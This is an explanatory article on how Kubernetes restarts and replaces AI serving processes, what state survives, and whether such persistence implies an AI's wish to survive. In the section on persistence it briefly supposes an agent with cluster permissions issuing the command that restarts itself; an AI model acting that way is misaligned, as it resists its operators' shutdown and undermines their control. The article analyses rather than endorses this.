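# Self-healing infrastructure and the persistence of AI services: self-preservation without motivation

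## What is self-healing infrastructure, and why does it raise a question about AI?

Self-healing infrastructure is software that automatically restarts, moves or replaces the failed parts of a computer system. The best-known example is Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. The human operators in charge of a service give Kubernetes a written description of what should be running, and it continually adjusts the machines to match. ChatGPT and Claude both run on Kubernetes.

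Suppose a company runs a chatbot using three identical copies of a program, each with a language model loaded into memory. An engineer logs in to one of the machines and kills the copy running there. The other two handle all the requests for a while, then a new copy starts with the same model loaded, without a command from anyone. If the engineer kills that copy too, another replaces it.

The Kubernetes documentation on self-healing lists two mechanisms that can produce the replacement. If only the process has died, the kubelet, a small program on the same machine, restarts it. If the whole machine has failed, a controller elsewhere in the system creates a new copy, which can start on a different machine. In the meantime, Kubernetes stops routing customers' requests to the dead copy. Neither mechanism fixes bugs in the program, so a program with a bug that makes it crash at startup will keep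 crashing and restarting until a person fixes the bug.

### Containers, pods and the control plane

Engineers make the program easy to replace by packaging it in a container, which holds the program and the files it needs and isolates them from whatever else is running on the machine. In their retrospective *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (2016), Burns, Grant and three other Google engineers explain that a well-made container carries almost everything the program depends on apart from the core of the operating system. Any machine with a suitable operating system (and, for a large language model, suitable chips) can therefore run it, so losing one machine matters little.

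A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops. It holds one or more containers that run together on one machine. A chatbot's pod might contain the serving program and a helper that copies the program's logs to storage and keeps working even if the program hangs. Interchangeable copies of a pod are called replicas. The engineer in the example killed a process in one of three replicas.

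Red Hat's explainer describes a cluster as a control plane and the machines, or nodes, that do the work. The control plane stores the description of what should be running and runs the controllers. In O'Reilly's *Reconciliation Loops*, its components include an API server, which takes in requests and records changes in a database called etcd; a scheduler, which picks a node for each new pod; and a controller manager, which runs the loops that restore the described state.

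The description is declarative, meaning that it gives the result but not the steps. A script would instead list the steps, "first do A, then B, then C" in the words of the Kubernetes overview. It might start a copy on machine 4, then on machine 7, then on machine 9. Once it has finished, nothing replaces the lost copy if machine 7 fails an hour later. A declarative description, such as "three replicas of this container, each with one GPU", stays in force until someone changes it. The Kubernetes documentation calls such an entry a "record of intent", and the intent belongs to whoever wrote the entry.

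### One turn of the loop

The *Controllers* page of the Kubernetes documentation explains the loop with the example of a room thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, which is the desired state. The room's actual temperature is the observed state. The thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the set temperature, and it keeps doing so as long as it has power.

A reconciliation controller does the same with records in the control plane. The record for each object has a spec field, which holds the desired state, and a status field, which holds the latest report of the observed state. For the chatbot, the spec gives a desired number of replicas, d = 3. After the engineer has wrecked one pod beyond restarting, the controller counts the matching pods and finds o = 2. It then acts on the difference:

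d − o = 3 − 2 = 1

so it creates one pod. If the difference is negative, it deletes the surplus pods. At zero it does nothing. Then it counts again.

The controller starts programs indirectly. It requests a new pod from the API server, the scheduler assigns that pod to a node, and the kubelet on the node starts the containers. Other software can change d, the desired number of pods. An autoscaler, for instance, raises d when demand grows and lowers it when demand falls, but the controller still handles creating and deleting pods. The arithmetic is the same whether the pod contains a language model or a payroll database. In a busy cluster, failures and changes may come so often that the cluster never reaches a stable state, which the Kubernetes project treats as normal as long as the controllers keep running.

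### How a controller recovers from its own crash

Controllers are programs too, and they fail. A controller could be designed to create one new pod for each message that a pod has died. If the controller is down when a message arrives, it misses the message, and the service runs one copy short from then on. The controller might also create a replacement, crash before recording that it did so, and create a second one after restarting. To prevent both errors, engineers would have to guarantee that the system never loses a message or handles one twice, which is hard across thousands of machines.

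A reconciliation controller avoids the problem because its decisions depend only on the present state. After a restart, it reads the desired state from the control plane, counts the pods and acts on the difference. Messages about changes still reach it, but they only prompt a new count. Burns and colleagues attribute the robustness of the loops to this reliance on the present state, because a controller that fails or restarts "simply picks up where it left off". Human operators can also run the control plane with spare capacity, so that another part takes over a failed controller's work.

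All of this depends on the stored description staying intact and readable. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes*, an older post about the company's research clusters, calls the API servers and etcd, which provide access to that description and store it, critical to a healthy cluster.

### From Borg to Kubernetes

Google's engineers developed this design before today's large language models existed. By 2016, when Burns and colleagues published their account, Google had been managing containers for more than ten years and had built three systems to do it.

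The earliest of them, Borg, replaced two tools, one for long-running services and one for batch jobs (work that runs to completion and stops), largely to cut costs. Services that face users reserve more capacity than they normally need, in case of a spike, and Borg let batch jobs use the idle remainder. Each container also reported its condition at a fixed web address, and Borg killed and restarted any container that reported itself unhealthy. The engineers called this self-healing.

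Omega began as an effort to tidy up Borg's software. It kept the state of the whole cluster in one central store, which separate components could read and change as peers, whereas Borg had passed every change through a single master program. Google later added many of Omega's ideas to Borg. It developed Kubernetes last, when it was selling cloud computing and outside developers had become interested in containers. Google released Kubernetes as open source and, in 2015, donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body.

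All three systems use the reconciliation loop. Burns and colleagues describe the Kubernetes version as choreography: many small controllers each manage one aspect of the cluster, and their combined effects produce the overall behaviour. They deliberately avoided a central program with a master plan, which they thought would be easier to build at first but more brittle later. No single component therefore "keeps the chatbot alive". One program counts pods, another assigns them to machines, and another starts containers.

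### Models, services and agents

People often say "the AI" came back after a crash without distinguishing between a model, an AI service and an agent. A model is the trained weights, a large collection of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. An AI service is a deployed program that uses a model to answer requests. An agent is a service that plans and acts over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors.

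The engineer in the example killed part of an AI service, but this did not put the model at risk, because its weights stayed in storage and the new process loaded them from there. Human operators can also replace the model while keeping the same service, and from then on the controllers restore the service with the new model.

Recovery is harder for agents because a half-finished task has a history that must survive the failure. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes one solution. Anthropic at first put every component of an agent into one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then separated the harness (the loop that calls the model and passes its commands to tools) from the sandbox where the model's code runs, and they kept a log of everything that has happened in the session outside both.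 If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as an error, and Claude can decide to retry in a new sandbox.

The components can be replaced much like pods. A controller can maintain three replicas just by counting them, but an agent in the middle of a task needs a record of what it has already done.

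### How much AI runs on Kubernetes

In its annual survey, published in January, CNCF (2026) found that 66% of organisations that host generative AI models use Kubernetes for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Among organisations that use containers, 82% run Kubernetes in production. In *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice*, a report from the KubeCon conference in November, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) still relied on the 66% figure and concluded that a majority of AI users depend on Kubernetes.

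That conclusion may well be right, but the survey cannot establish it. It counts organisations, so a firm with one small model counts as much as OpenAI. CNCF also hosts the Kubernetes project, and its survey respondents are probably keener on Kubernetes than most people. Counts of developers give a more mixed picture. CNCF (2025), reporting research with the analysis firm SlashData, found that only 41% of professional AI developers were "cloud native", meaning, roughly, that they build with containers and related tools. It also found that 30% of AI developers use managed machine-learning platforms, which hide the infrastructure. SlashData's Liam Bollmann-Dodd argued that most AI developers still depend on cloud native systems in their daily work, and a developer on a managed platform could easily be using Kubernetes without knowing it. By March 2026, CNCF (2026) put the number of cloud native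 AI developers at 7.3 million.

The companies that run the largest services, and their suppliers, provide better evidence. According to CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study that an OpenAI engineer presented in November 2025, "Everything runs on Kubernetes" at OpenAI. A one-line change to a logging tool's settings freed 30,000 processor cores, which were returned to ChatGPT, other inference requests and experiments. When the launch of an image generator, ImageGen V1, overloaded OpenAI's systems, the company added chips from Google's cloud but kept the Kubernetes control planes with its main cloud provider, according to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*. One company can therefore store the description of what should run while another company's machines run it.

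AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* reported in July 2025 that Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, where a single cluster can have up to 100,000 nodes. Anthropic also uses Google's managed version, and the Google Cloud conference session *How Anthropic uses GKE and TPUs to scale resilient AI* covered faster recovery from hardware failures. Failure is routine at this size. Mike Stefaniak, who heads Amazon's container business, told the November conference that AI workloads can start tens of thousands of GPU machines per cluster, "and things break at that scale". A company could hardly run such a service if it had to send a person to restart each broken copy.

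### Persistence and wanting to survive

A database on the same cluster restarts after a crash just as the chatbot does, and people don't take this as a sign that it wants to survive. They are less sure about language models. A model can produce text about its own shutdown, and an agent with permission to change the cluster could in principle issue the command that restarts it. These abilities raise a practical question and a question about causes.

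The question is whether this kind of hosting makes an AI service persist and resist removal, where removal means ending the service so that nothing automatic brings it back. Stopping a program is easy, but it does not necessarily remove it. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a test on an experimental cluster of 130,000 nodes in which a queueing controller, Kueue, stopped 39,000 low-priority pods in 93 seconds to make room for more important jobs. Later in the test, traffic to an inference service rose, and Kueue stopped some of those more important jobs as well. When the traffic fell, Kueue let those jobs back in from the queue.

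Self-healing infrastructure raises the question of whether an AI service persists because of anything like a desire to survive. *De facto persistence* is a service's tendency to keep running or to return after disturbances, whatever the cause. *Motivated self-preservation* is behaviour that a system selects because it keeps the system running, either as an end in itself or as a means to finishing a task. The restarted chatbot has de facto persistence. Showing motivated self-preservation would require evidence about how the chatbot selects its actions, and the restart provides none, because the controller would have restarted any program in the same way.

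## What happens, step by step, when a running AI service is killed?

Suppose each of the chatbot's three replicas runs on its own machine and holds a 203 GiB language model split across four GPUs. The human operators have described the service in a Deployment, a type of Kubernetes record for programs that should run continuously. A serving process might crash, a person might delete a pod, or a whole machine might fail. A different component responds in each case, and recovery can take from half a minute to more than 15 minutes. Loading the model and deliberate delays take up most of that time.

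The delays given here are the defaults in the current Kubernetes documentation, and operators can change most of them. The latest version as of early December 2026 is 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026).

### A process crashes

One serving process runs out of memory and exits. Arslan's *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes* explains that the kubelet on that machine detects this by comparing the pods assigned to the machine with the containers actually running there. One container is missing, so the kubelet restarts it inside the same pod, without involving other machines.

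Each pod has a restart policy that determines when the kubelet restarts its containers. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the possible values are Always, OnFailure and Never, and a Deployment accepts only Always. Under Always, the kubelet restarts a container even if its program exited successfully. It would therefore restart a chatbot program that shut itself down cleanly, just as it would after a crash.

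The first restart is immediate. If the program crashes again, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before restarting it, and the delay doubles with each further crash up to a cap of 300 seconds. Once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble, the kubelet treats its next crash as the first. The growing delay keeps a failing container from monopolising the kubelet, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5593*, a design proposal for making the cap adjustable.

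A program that hangs is harder to detect, because its process still exists and the kubelet's comparison shows nothing missing. Operators can add health probes to detect hangs. In a liveness probe, the kubelet regularly sends the program a request or runs a command inside its container, and restarts the container after too many failures. A readiness probe works similarly but determines only whether the copy should receive customers' requests. If it fails, a controller removes the pod's address from the list of available copies, and the process keeps running.

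Large models also need a startup probe, which delays the other two until the program has finished starting. Without one, a liveness probe that allowed only a minute of failures would kill a model that needs eight minutes to load, and then kill the next attempt too. All three probes are optional, and a hung copy with no liveness probe can stay hung until a person steps in.

Crashes of this kind are common. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesthitipitak, Feigin et al., 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas of various models. That is about one restart per replica every three days, so a service with three replicas could expect roughly one a day. Restarts are this frequent partly because a large model runs as several worker processes, usually one per GPU, and the failure of one worker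 can force all of them to restart. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. The count leaves out programs stuck in a crash loop, and it covers only restarts in place, so it doesn't show how often whole machines failed.

### A person deletes a pod

Next, an engineer deletes one of the three pods with a Kubernetes command. The API server marks the pod as terminating and gives it a grace period of 30 seconds. The kubelet on the pod's machine signals the program to finish its work. If any process is still running when the grace period ends, the kubelet has it killed.

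The ReplicaSet controller, the program that counts pods, creates the replacement. The kubelet does not restart the old container, because its pod is no longer meant to run. The Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet, a record of the desired number of pods, and the ReplicaSet controller maintains that number. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026) demonstrates the process with three copies of a web server. The API server notifies the ReplicaSet controller of every change over an open connection, so the controller detects the deletion almost at once. It stops counting the terminating pod, finds two pods instead of the desired three, and requests a new one without waiting for the old process to exit.

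The new pod has the same specification but a new name and identity. Kubernetes replaces pods with near-identical ones and never moves a pod from one machine to another. It adds the new pod's address to the list of available copies once the pod's readiness probe succeeds.

The controller can miscount pods because it counts them in a local copy of the cluster's records, which lags slightly behind the originals. Just after requesting a pod, it could count again, still find two and request another. According to Arslan, the controller prevents this by keeping a record of how many new pods are due and doing nothing more until its local copy has caught up.

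If every GPU in the cluster is busy, the replacement has to wait until the old pod releases its four GPUs, which can take the full 30 seconds.

### A whole machine fails

When a machine loses power, its kubelet stops too, so the control plane has to infer the failure from missing heartbeats. Each kubelet sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds by renewing a small record in the control plane. The node controller checks every machine every 5 seconds and, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, changes a machine's condition to Unknown after 50 seconds without contact. Since the last heartbeat may have come up to 10 seconds before the power failed, detection takes roughly 40 to 55 seconds.

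The node controller then puts a taint on the machine, a mark that keeps pods away. The scheduler places no new pods there, but Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* explains that every ordinary pod is automatically allowed to stay on an unreachable machine for 300 seconds. After that, a separate controller evicts the pod by marking it for deletion. Only then does the ReplicaSet controller count two pods where there should be three, and the remaining steps are the same as for a deleted pod.

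The five-minute wait exists because an unreachable machine may be healthy. LearnKube points out that if the control plane reacted within seconds, a brief network fault could cause dozens of needless replacements and do more harm than the fault. A machine that has lost its connection also can't receive the order to stop its pods. They may keep running after the controller has created replacements, leaving four copies of the chatbot when the description specifies three.

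An extra copy of a chatbot does little harm, but two copies of a database writing to the same disk could corrupt the data. Kubernetes may therefore wait about six more minutes before it attaches the disk to another machine. According to LearnKube, total recovery in such cases takes over ten minutes.

The node controller is even more cautious when many machines disappear together. Kubernetes' *Nodes* describes the limits, which apply separately to each availability zone (a group of machines that could fail together, such as one data centre). Normally the controller starts evictions on at most one machine every 10 seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone are unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops evicting altogether in a cluster of 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone appears dead, it evicts nothing, because the control plane has most likely lost its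 own connection.

The delay can also be shorter. When a cloud machine becomes unhealthy, the node controller checks with the cloud provider whether the machine still exists. If it doesn't, the controller deletes the machine's record, and Kubernetes can remove the machine's pods before the five minutes are up.

### Adding up the recovery time

The new copy cannot answer requests until it has loaded the model. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports measurements for a 203 GiB model on four GPUs, the set-up in this example. With default settings, loading and preparing the model took 457 seconds on a fresh machine and 463 seconds on one that had run it before.

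A fresh machine may also have to download the container image, the packaged files a container starts from. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports that this took two and a half minutes at H Company, which runs its AI agents on Kubernetes.

| | Process crash | Deleted pod | Failed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | about 0 s | about 0 s | 50 s |
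| Waiting before the new copy starts | 0 s | up to 30 s | 300 s |
| Downloading the image | 0 s | 0 s | 150 s |
| Loading and preparing the model | 463 s | 463 s | 457 s |
| Total | 463 s (7.7 min) | 493 s (8.2 min) | 957 s (16 min) |

The second column assumes that the replacement has to reuse the deleted pod's GPUs, and the third assumes that another machine has four free GPUs. The totals are probably a little low, because AWS counted only the time spent loading the weights and compiling the model into code tuned for the GPU. The program has to start first, which took 26 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model in *InstantInfer* (2026).

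Copying weights from Amazon's storage service to the GPUs took 423 of the 457 seconds. For a 64 GiB model, copying took only 29 seconds and compilation took 53. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed 22 models and found that loading time grows in direct proportion to the size of the weights, even when the files are already in the machine's main memory. A small model, with 3 billion parameters, took 20 seconds from start to finish.

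Other measurements suggest that the totals in the table are realistic. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports a twentyfold improvement in recovery time, to about 30 seconds, which implies that ordinary systems take about ten minutes. H Company's largest models used to take up to 27 minutes to start.

Engineers have brought these times down a long way. By changing settings and keeping the compiled code on the machine's disk, AWS cut the start-up of the 203 GiB model to 60 seconds on a fresh machine and 32 seconds on one that had run it before. H Company saved about 145 seconds by downloading images to its machines in advance. With both improvements, recovery from a crash takes about half a minute, and recovery from a machine failure takes

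50 + 300 + 5 + 60 = 415 seconds,

or about seven minutes. Nearly six of those are detection and deliberate waiting, so faster loading would barely help any further. Operators who want a quicker recovery can shorten the 300 seconds for a particular service, at the risk of replacing copies that were only briefly out of contact.

Saereesthitipitak and colleagues went further with a system for crashes that leave the GPU intact. A separate process owns the GPU memory that holds the weights, so the weights stay there when the serving process dies. A second serving process, already initialised, waits on the same GPUs and takes over in under 7 seconds. This uses 4 to 8 GiB of memory per GPU. They estimate that the system would have saved 79% of the GPU time their cluster lost to recovery.

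During any of these recoveries, the two surviving replicas share the work of three, so each handles 50% more requests than before. If they have no spare capacity, customers wait longer or get errors. Requests in progress on the failed replica also lose their working data, which took more than 20 seconds to recompute in the tests in *FailSafe* (2025). LearnKube distinguishes automatic recovery, which Kubernetes provides by default, from high availability, where users don't notice the failure. High availability depends on how people design the service. For instance, if all three replicas ran on one machine, they would all be lost when that machine failed.

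### Machine repair and GitOps

A replacement pod needs a working machine, but heartbeats are a poor test of whether a machine can run an AI service. The kubelet runs on the CPU, so it can keep sending heartbeats while a GPU is broken. Large operators therefore add their own checks and repairs.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system for a training run that used about 80% of its resources for inference. When a machine failed, one component marked it unhealthy so that the scheduler would not choose it again. The scheduler then restarted the affected group of serving pods on healthy GPUs, pausing less important work if it needed the space. Some healthy machines also had to restart, because the GPUs in a group must be close together on the network. People still had to do some repairs. In a cloud, another control loop can request extra machines from the provider when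 the cluster runs short.

All of these loops take the Deployment record as given. GitOps adds an outer loop that checks the record itself. The team describes the service in files in a Git repository, which keeps every past version of them, and a tool such as Argo CD or Flux applies that description to the cluster. The outer loop uses the files as the desired state and the cluster's own records as the observed state.

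In an example from Panaversity, a teaching site, the repository specifies three replicas of an agent, and someone changes the Deployment by hand to specify ten. The ReplicaSet controller creates seven more pods. Argo CD then detects that the Deployment differs from the repository and changes the number back to three, and the ReplicaSet controller deletes the seven pods. The inner loop worked correctly both times, but the final number was the one in the repository because the outer loop can rewrite the record that the inner loop follows.

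Argo CD does not automatically correct changes made directly in the cluster unless operators turn on a setting called self-heal, according to its documentation. Flux normally re-applies the repository's description on a timer. An engineer therefore has to know which tool a team uses, and with which settings, to predict whether a manual change will last or whether an outer loop will recreate a deleted Deployment.

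### What restarts the control plane?

The control plane runs on machines that can fail in the same ways. Operators of important clusters usually run three copies of it, each with its own API server, scheduler, controller manager and etcd database. The databases keep the same records and accept a change once a majority of them has stored it, so losing one of the three copies does not stop the cluster.

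The controller managers have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work. LearnKube describes what would happen if all three responded to a new Deployment for three pods. Each would create its own set, making nine pods, and then each would try to delete six. The cluster would eventually settle on three, after several rounds of wasted work. To avoid this, the controller managers compete for a lease, a short-lived record in the control plane, and only the holder acts. In LearnKube's example, the lease lasts 15 seconds unless the holder renews it, so a standby can take over soon after the holder crashes. The new holder starts by counting the pods, as a restarted controller does.

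The crashed component also restarts. In clusters built with kubeadm, the standard installation tool, a kubelet on each control-plane machine restarts the API server and the controllers from description files on that machine's disk. The operating system restarts the kubelet. Restarting an API server used to risk overloading etcd, because every controller would reconnect and request full lists of records at the same moment. Version 1.37 makes permanent a safeguard in which the API server rejects the excess requests and has the senders retry later.

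The chatbot can keep answering throughout, because customers' requests do not pass through the control plane. *Scalable AI Inference* (2026) reports an experiment that sent a steady stream of requests to a model on a one-machine cluster. Errors did not increase when the control plane and the software that runs containers were restarted. When the pod that held the model was terminated, errors rose until its replacement was ready. The control plane was down only briefly, so the experiment is weak evidence about long outages. In a long outage, the kubelets would still restart crashed containers, but the cluster could not replace a pod from a failed machine.

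### Where self-healing stops

If an engineer releases a version of the chatbot that crashes as soon as it starts, the kubelet will restart it about 16 times in the first hour and 12 times an hour after that, with no limit on the number of attempts. If a program leaks memory and crashes once an hour, the growing delay between restarts doesn't apply, because the program has run for more than ten minutes each time. It restarts immediately after each crash, and the fault can go unnoticed for weeks. A storage fault can also block recovery by making the weights unavailable to a new copy.

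Replacement also depends on free hardware. When no machine has four free GPUs, the new pod stays in the Pending state, and the ReplicaSet controller does nothing more because the pod already exists. The problem is worse when a model is too large for one machine and each replica consists of several pods. Kubernetes normally places pods one at a time, so two half-placed replicas can each hold GPUs that the other needs, and neither can start. Kubernetes 1.37 includes a test version of gang scheduling, which places a group of pods only when there is room for all of them. Many companies avoid the shortage by paying for spare GPUs that sit partly idle, a practice that Saereesthitipitak and colleagues describe as routine in production.

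The loops also cannot check whether a description is right. If someone commits a file that names the wrong model, the controllers will start the wrong model in all three replicas and restart it whenever it crashes. If an engineer corrects the Deployment by hand, the GitOps tool may put the mistake back. If the repository contains no resources at all, Argo CD will not automatically delete everything in the cluster unless operators have allowed it to, but it has no such protection against a file that specifies 30 replicas instead of 3.

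Finally, the stored records can be lost. If a fire destroyed all three control-plane machines and there was no backup of etcd, the controllers would have no record of how many pods to restore. The chatbot's pods might keep running for a while, and the kubelets on their machines could still restart them after a crash, but nothing would replace a pod whose machine failed. A team that uses GitOps would still have its description in the repository, but Argo CD usually runs inside a cluster, so a person would first have to build a new cluster and install Argo CD there.

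## What exactly survives a restart?

When the ReplicaSet controller replaces a lost pod, the chatbot has three replicas again and answers questions as before. The old pod's working memory and most of its files are gone. Customers may never notice, or they may find that an agent has forgotten a month of conversations, depending on where the developers stored the data.

### The process, its files and its name

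The process never survives a restart, and its working memory is lost with it. That memory includes the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores what the model has already computed for each piece of text in its current conversations. The new process starts with an empty cache.

Files that the program wrote inside its container are also lost. IBM's *Volumes* explains that when the kubelet restarts a crashed container, the container starts with a clean state. To keep files, developers have to put them in a volume, a directory that Kubernetes attaches to the container. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, data in any volume survives a container restart, but only a persistent volume outlives its pod. An ephemeral volume is lost with the pod, and the replacement pod gets a new, empty one, even if the two pods are otherwise identical.

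Besides its new name, the replacement pod gets a new unique ID and network address. Customers don't see the change because they reach the chatbot through a Service, a Kubernetes record that gives a group of pods one lasting name and passes each request to a pod that is ready.

Some programs, such as databases, need copies that are not interchangeable, so operators can use a StatefulSet instead of a Deployment. A StatefulSet gives each pod what Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* calls a "sticky identity". If the pod web-1 is lost with its machine, the replacement is also called web-1 and has the same network name and persistent volume, but it has a new unique ID and a new process.

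The weights survive a crash because they are kept in storage and answering questions doesn't change them. Operators can keep the stored copy in cloud storage or on a persistent volume, or package it as an image that Kubernetes mounts in each new pod. The controllers don't create or back up this copy.

For a pod in a Deployment, the results are as follows.

| | Container restarts in the same pod | New pod replaces the old one |
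|---|---|---|
| Process memory, including the KV cache | lost | lost |
| Files inside the container | lost | lost |
| Ephemeral volume | kept | lost |
| Persistent volume | kept | kept, if the new pod attaches it |
| Pod's ID and network address | kept | new |
| Service's name | kept | kept |
| Weights in outside storage | kept | kept |

### Saved conversations and memories

Someone therefore has to set up storage for anything a service learns while it runs. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined how often developers of AI agents do this. It studied agents built with LangGraph, a popular open-source framework that can save conversations, pause a task until a person approves the next step, and resume interrupted work. Container platforms, by contrast, treat every container as disposable.

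To find where these two designs conflict, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, pair statements from LangGraph's documentation with conflicting statements from the documentation of Kubernetes, Docker (a tool for running containers) and Docker Compose (which runs several containers together). In one pair, LangGraph's server allows 180 seconds to finish running work, but Docker by default kills a container 10 seconds after telling it to stop. Two of the researchers checked the 45 candidate conflicts, rejected 11 and merged the rest into 14 "operational contracts". Each contract is a guarantee that a deployment must provide for the agent to keep working properly through an event such as a restart. Four concern saved state and eight running work. The other two cover clients waiting for an answer and outside resources, such as rented sandboxes that keep running after a kill.

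They then searched GitHub, where 225,367 repositories mentioned LangGraph. They kept Python projects that had at least 10 stars, used LangGraph in their own code and included files for building a container. They then checked by hand that the containers ran an agent, which left 433 systems.

Of these, 265 needed lasting state, usually because they held conversations over several turns. In 99 of the 265 (37.4%), a restart would erase a conversation, a memory or a paused task that the system was meant to keep. Replacing the container would erase such state in 110 (41.5%). Most of the 99 had no persistent storage, but 22 had some and never saved the agent's state there. Among 56 systems that pause for human approval, 23 would lose the paused task in a restart, so a person could return to approve an action and find that the agent had no record of the request.

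The gap between the two percentages comes from eleven systems whose state survives a restart but not a replacement. On Kubernetes, some of them might lose their state even in a restart, because Kubernetes discards a container's own files when it restarts the container, whereas Docker keeps them.

A service can also lose the context of a conversation when nothing has failed. Nineteen of the systems ran several replicas and needed lasting state, but in three of them the replicas did not all have access to the same state. If a user's next message went to a different replica, that replica might not have the earlier conversation.

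### A task in progress

Even if an agent's progress is saved, its interrupted task continues after a restart only if some program finds the task and resumes it. Mastouri and colleagues found that 54 of 61 systems that ran agents in the background shipped no mechanism for this. In 28 of those 54, the saved state would remain after the process ended, but nothing would resume the work. Of the other seven systems, six used a queue that hands a job out again if no worker has confirmed finishing it, and one looked for unfinished tasks whenever it started.

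These figures come from reading code, so the researchers also ran 12 of the systems and disturbed them in seven ways, including restarts, kills and container replacements. They wrote down most of their predictions beforehand. To test memory, they replayed old conversations, restarted the system, asked a question that depended on something said earlier, and checked whether the earlier text still reached the model. Every system used the same model, so the differences between systems could not have come from the model.

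Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred. Of the eight predicted passes, seven occurred and one test was inconclusive. The two failures that did not occur had both been predicted for a system from the teaching site Panaversity. The system's ready-made container image included safeguards that its repository did not show. An agent, IdeaGo, kept its completed steps after the interruption and listed the task as "in progress", but never resumed it. Another agent, LambChat, resumed its task within 30 seconds.

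Resuming a task can also repeat actions already taken. LangGraph's own server resumed interrupted tasks 10 to 221 seconds later, starting by repeating the interrupted step. If that step had already sent an email or charged a card, the customer could get a second email or charge. One research agent could not resume at all, and resubmitting its request repeated every model call from the beginning.

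A journal of completed actions can prevent some of the repetition. *Nexus* (2026), a paper from the company Nexilume about its own agent platform, tested a journal that gives each action a fixed identifier and stores the result. When the testers stopped a worker mid-task, the journal cut duplicated writes from six per task to zero. It added about 0.9 seconds to a task that ran normally. A journal alone can't help if the worker crashes after an action takes effect but before the journal records it. In that case, the system receiving the action has to recognise the identifier and ignore the repeat.

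Developers run into these failures. Mastouri and colleagues found 122 repairs in the histories of LangGraph projects, and 78% of them changed only the application's code. Interrupted tasks were the most common problem, with 23 repairs. Eleven of these were only partial, including eight that made the software report the interruption but not resume the task.

The percentages may not carry over to other kinds of agents. They describe one framework and public Python projects as of July 2026, and a company with paying customers has more reason to connect a proper database than a developer publishing an example. The researchers regard their failure rates as lower bounds, because they counted a guarantee as broken only when the files showed it. But the files can also make a system look worse than it is, as in the Panaversity case. The live tests covered each contract on only one to five systems,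 using Docker and Docker Compose rather than Kubernetes. They are good evidence that the researchers read the code correctly, but they provide little evidence of how common the failures are. It is much safer to conclude that running an agent in a container does not automatically give it lasting memory.

### A role that any copy can fill

The platform preserves a role, such as "a replica of this chatbot, reachable under this name", which any pod that matches the description can fill. What a particular copy has been told and has done survives only if people have arranged to store it.

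A stateless chatbot keeps nothing between requests. The customer's app sends the whole conversation with each new message, so all three replicas can take turns answering the same customer. No replica holds any history that a crash could erase, so a new copy works as well as the old one. Mastouri and colleagues classed 140 of their 433 systems as stateless by design.

Suppose an agent has handled a firm's invoices for six months and keeps its notes on a persistent volume. If its pod fails, the replacement attaches the volume and carries on from the notes. But if someone has edited the description to name an empty volume, the new pod still starts, passes its health probes and counts as a working replica, even though the agent has lost six months of notes. The controllers have worked as designed, because the description never specified what the volume should contain.

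Engineers are building tools for agents like this one. Kubernetes (2026) describes agents as typically "isolated, stateful, singleton workloads", so they are poorly suited to running as interchangeable replicas. Its *Agent Sandbox* project gives each agent a stable network name and optional persistent storage, and can pause an idle agent with its state intact.

Another project, agent-substrate, separates the agent from the pod. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that agents may work for a few seconds and then sit idle, so a permanent pod for each one is wasteful. Agent-substrate keeps a small pool of pods and assigns an agent to one when work arrives. In the article's example, three pods are waiting for work, and four suspended agents have no pod or running process but still exist as stored records.

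*New weights under the same name.* The chatbot's operators change the Deployment to load a newer model, and Kubernetes gradually replaces the three pods. The role survives the loss of both the process and the weights, because the Service keeps its name and customers keep using the same address. In a StatefulSet, the pods keep their individual names too, so the pod that replaces web-2 is also called web-2, though it runs the new model. If the service also stores memories, the new model will read notes that the old model wrote.

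### What could "self" refer to?

A chatbot's "I" could refer to several of these things. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists a model, a service, a character, a session and a conversational role. Philosophers call the choice between such candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin compare the main proposals in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). They ask which entity any beliefs or intentions would belong to, without assuming that language models have minds.

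If the AI were the hardware running the model, a machine failure would be final, but the hardware doesn't match anything a user would recognise as one speaker. A single conversation can move between servers in different cities, and one GPU can handle many conversations at once. The model, meaning the function that the weights define, survives every restart. It also stays the same within and across conversations, while its behaviour varies greatly from one conversation to another.

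Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the stable characters that models adopt. A crash destroys the instance's KV cache, but if the transcript survives, another copy of the same model can process it and rebuild almost exactly the same internal state. In their example, Claude writes a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a representation of the word "rabbit" is active inside the model before it starts the line. If the server changed halfway through, the rebuilt state would contain the same plan. They leave open whether this is one individual, interrupted and reconstructed, or a series of individuals. A different model given the same half-finished line might plan another ending, and they argue that a conversation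 that switches models probably contains two minds in succession.

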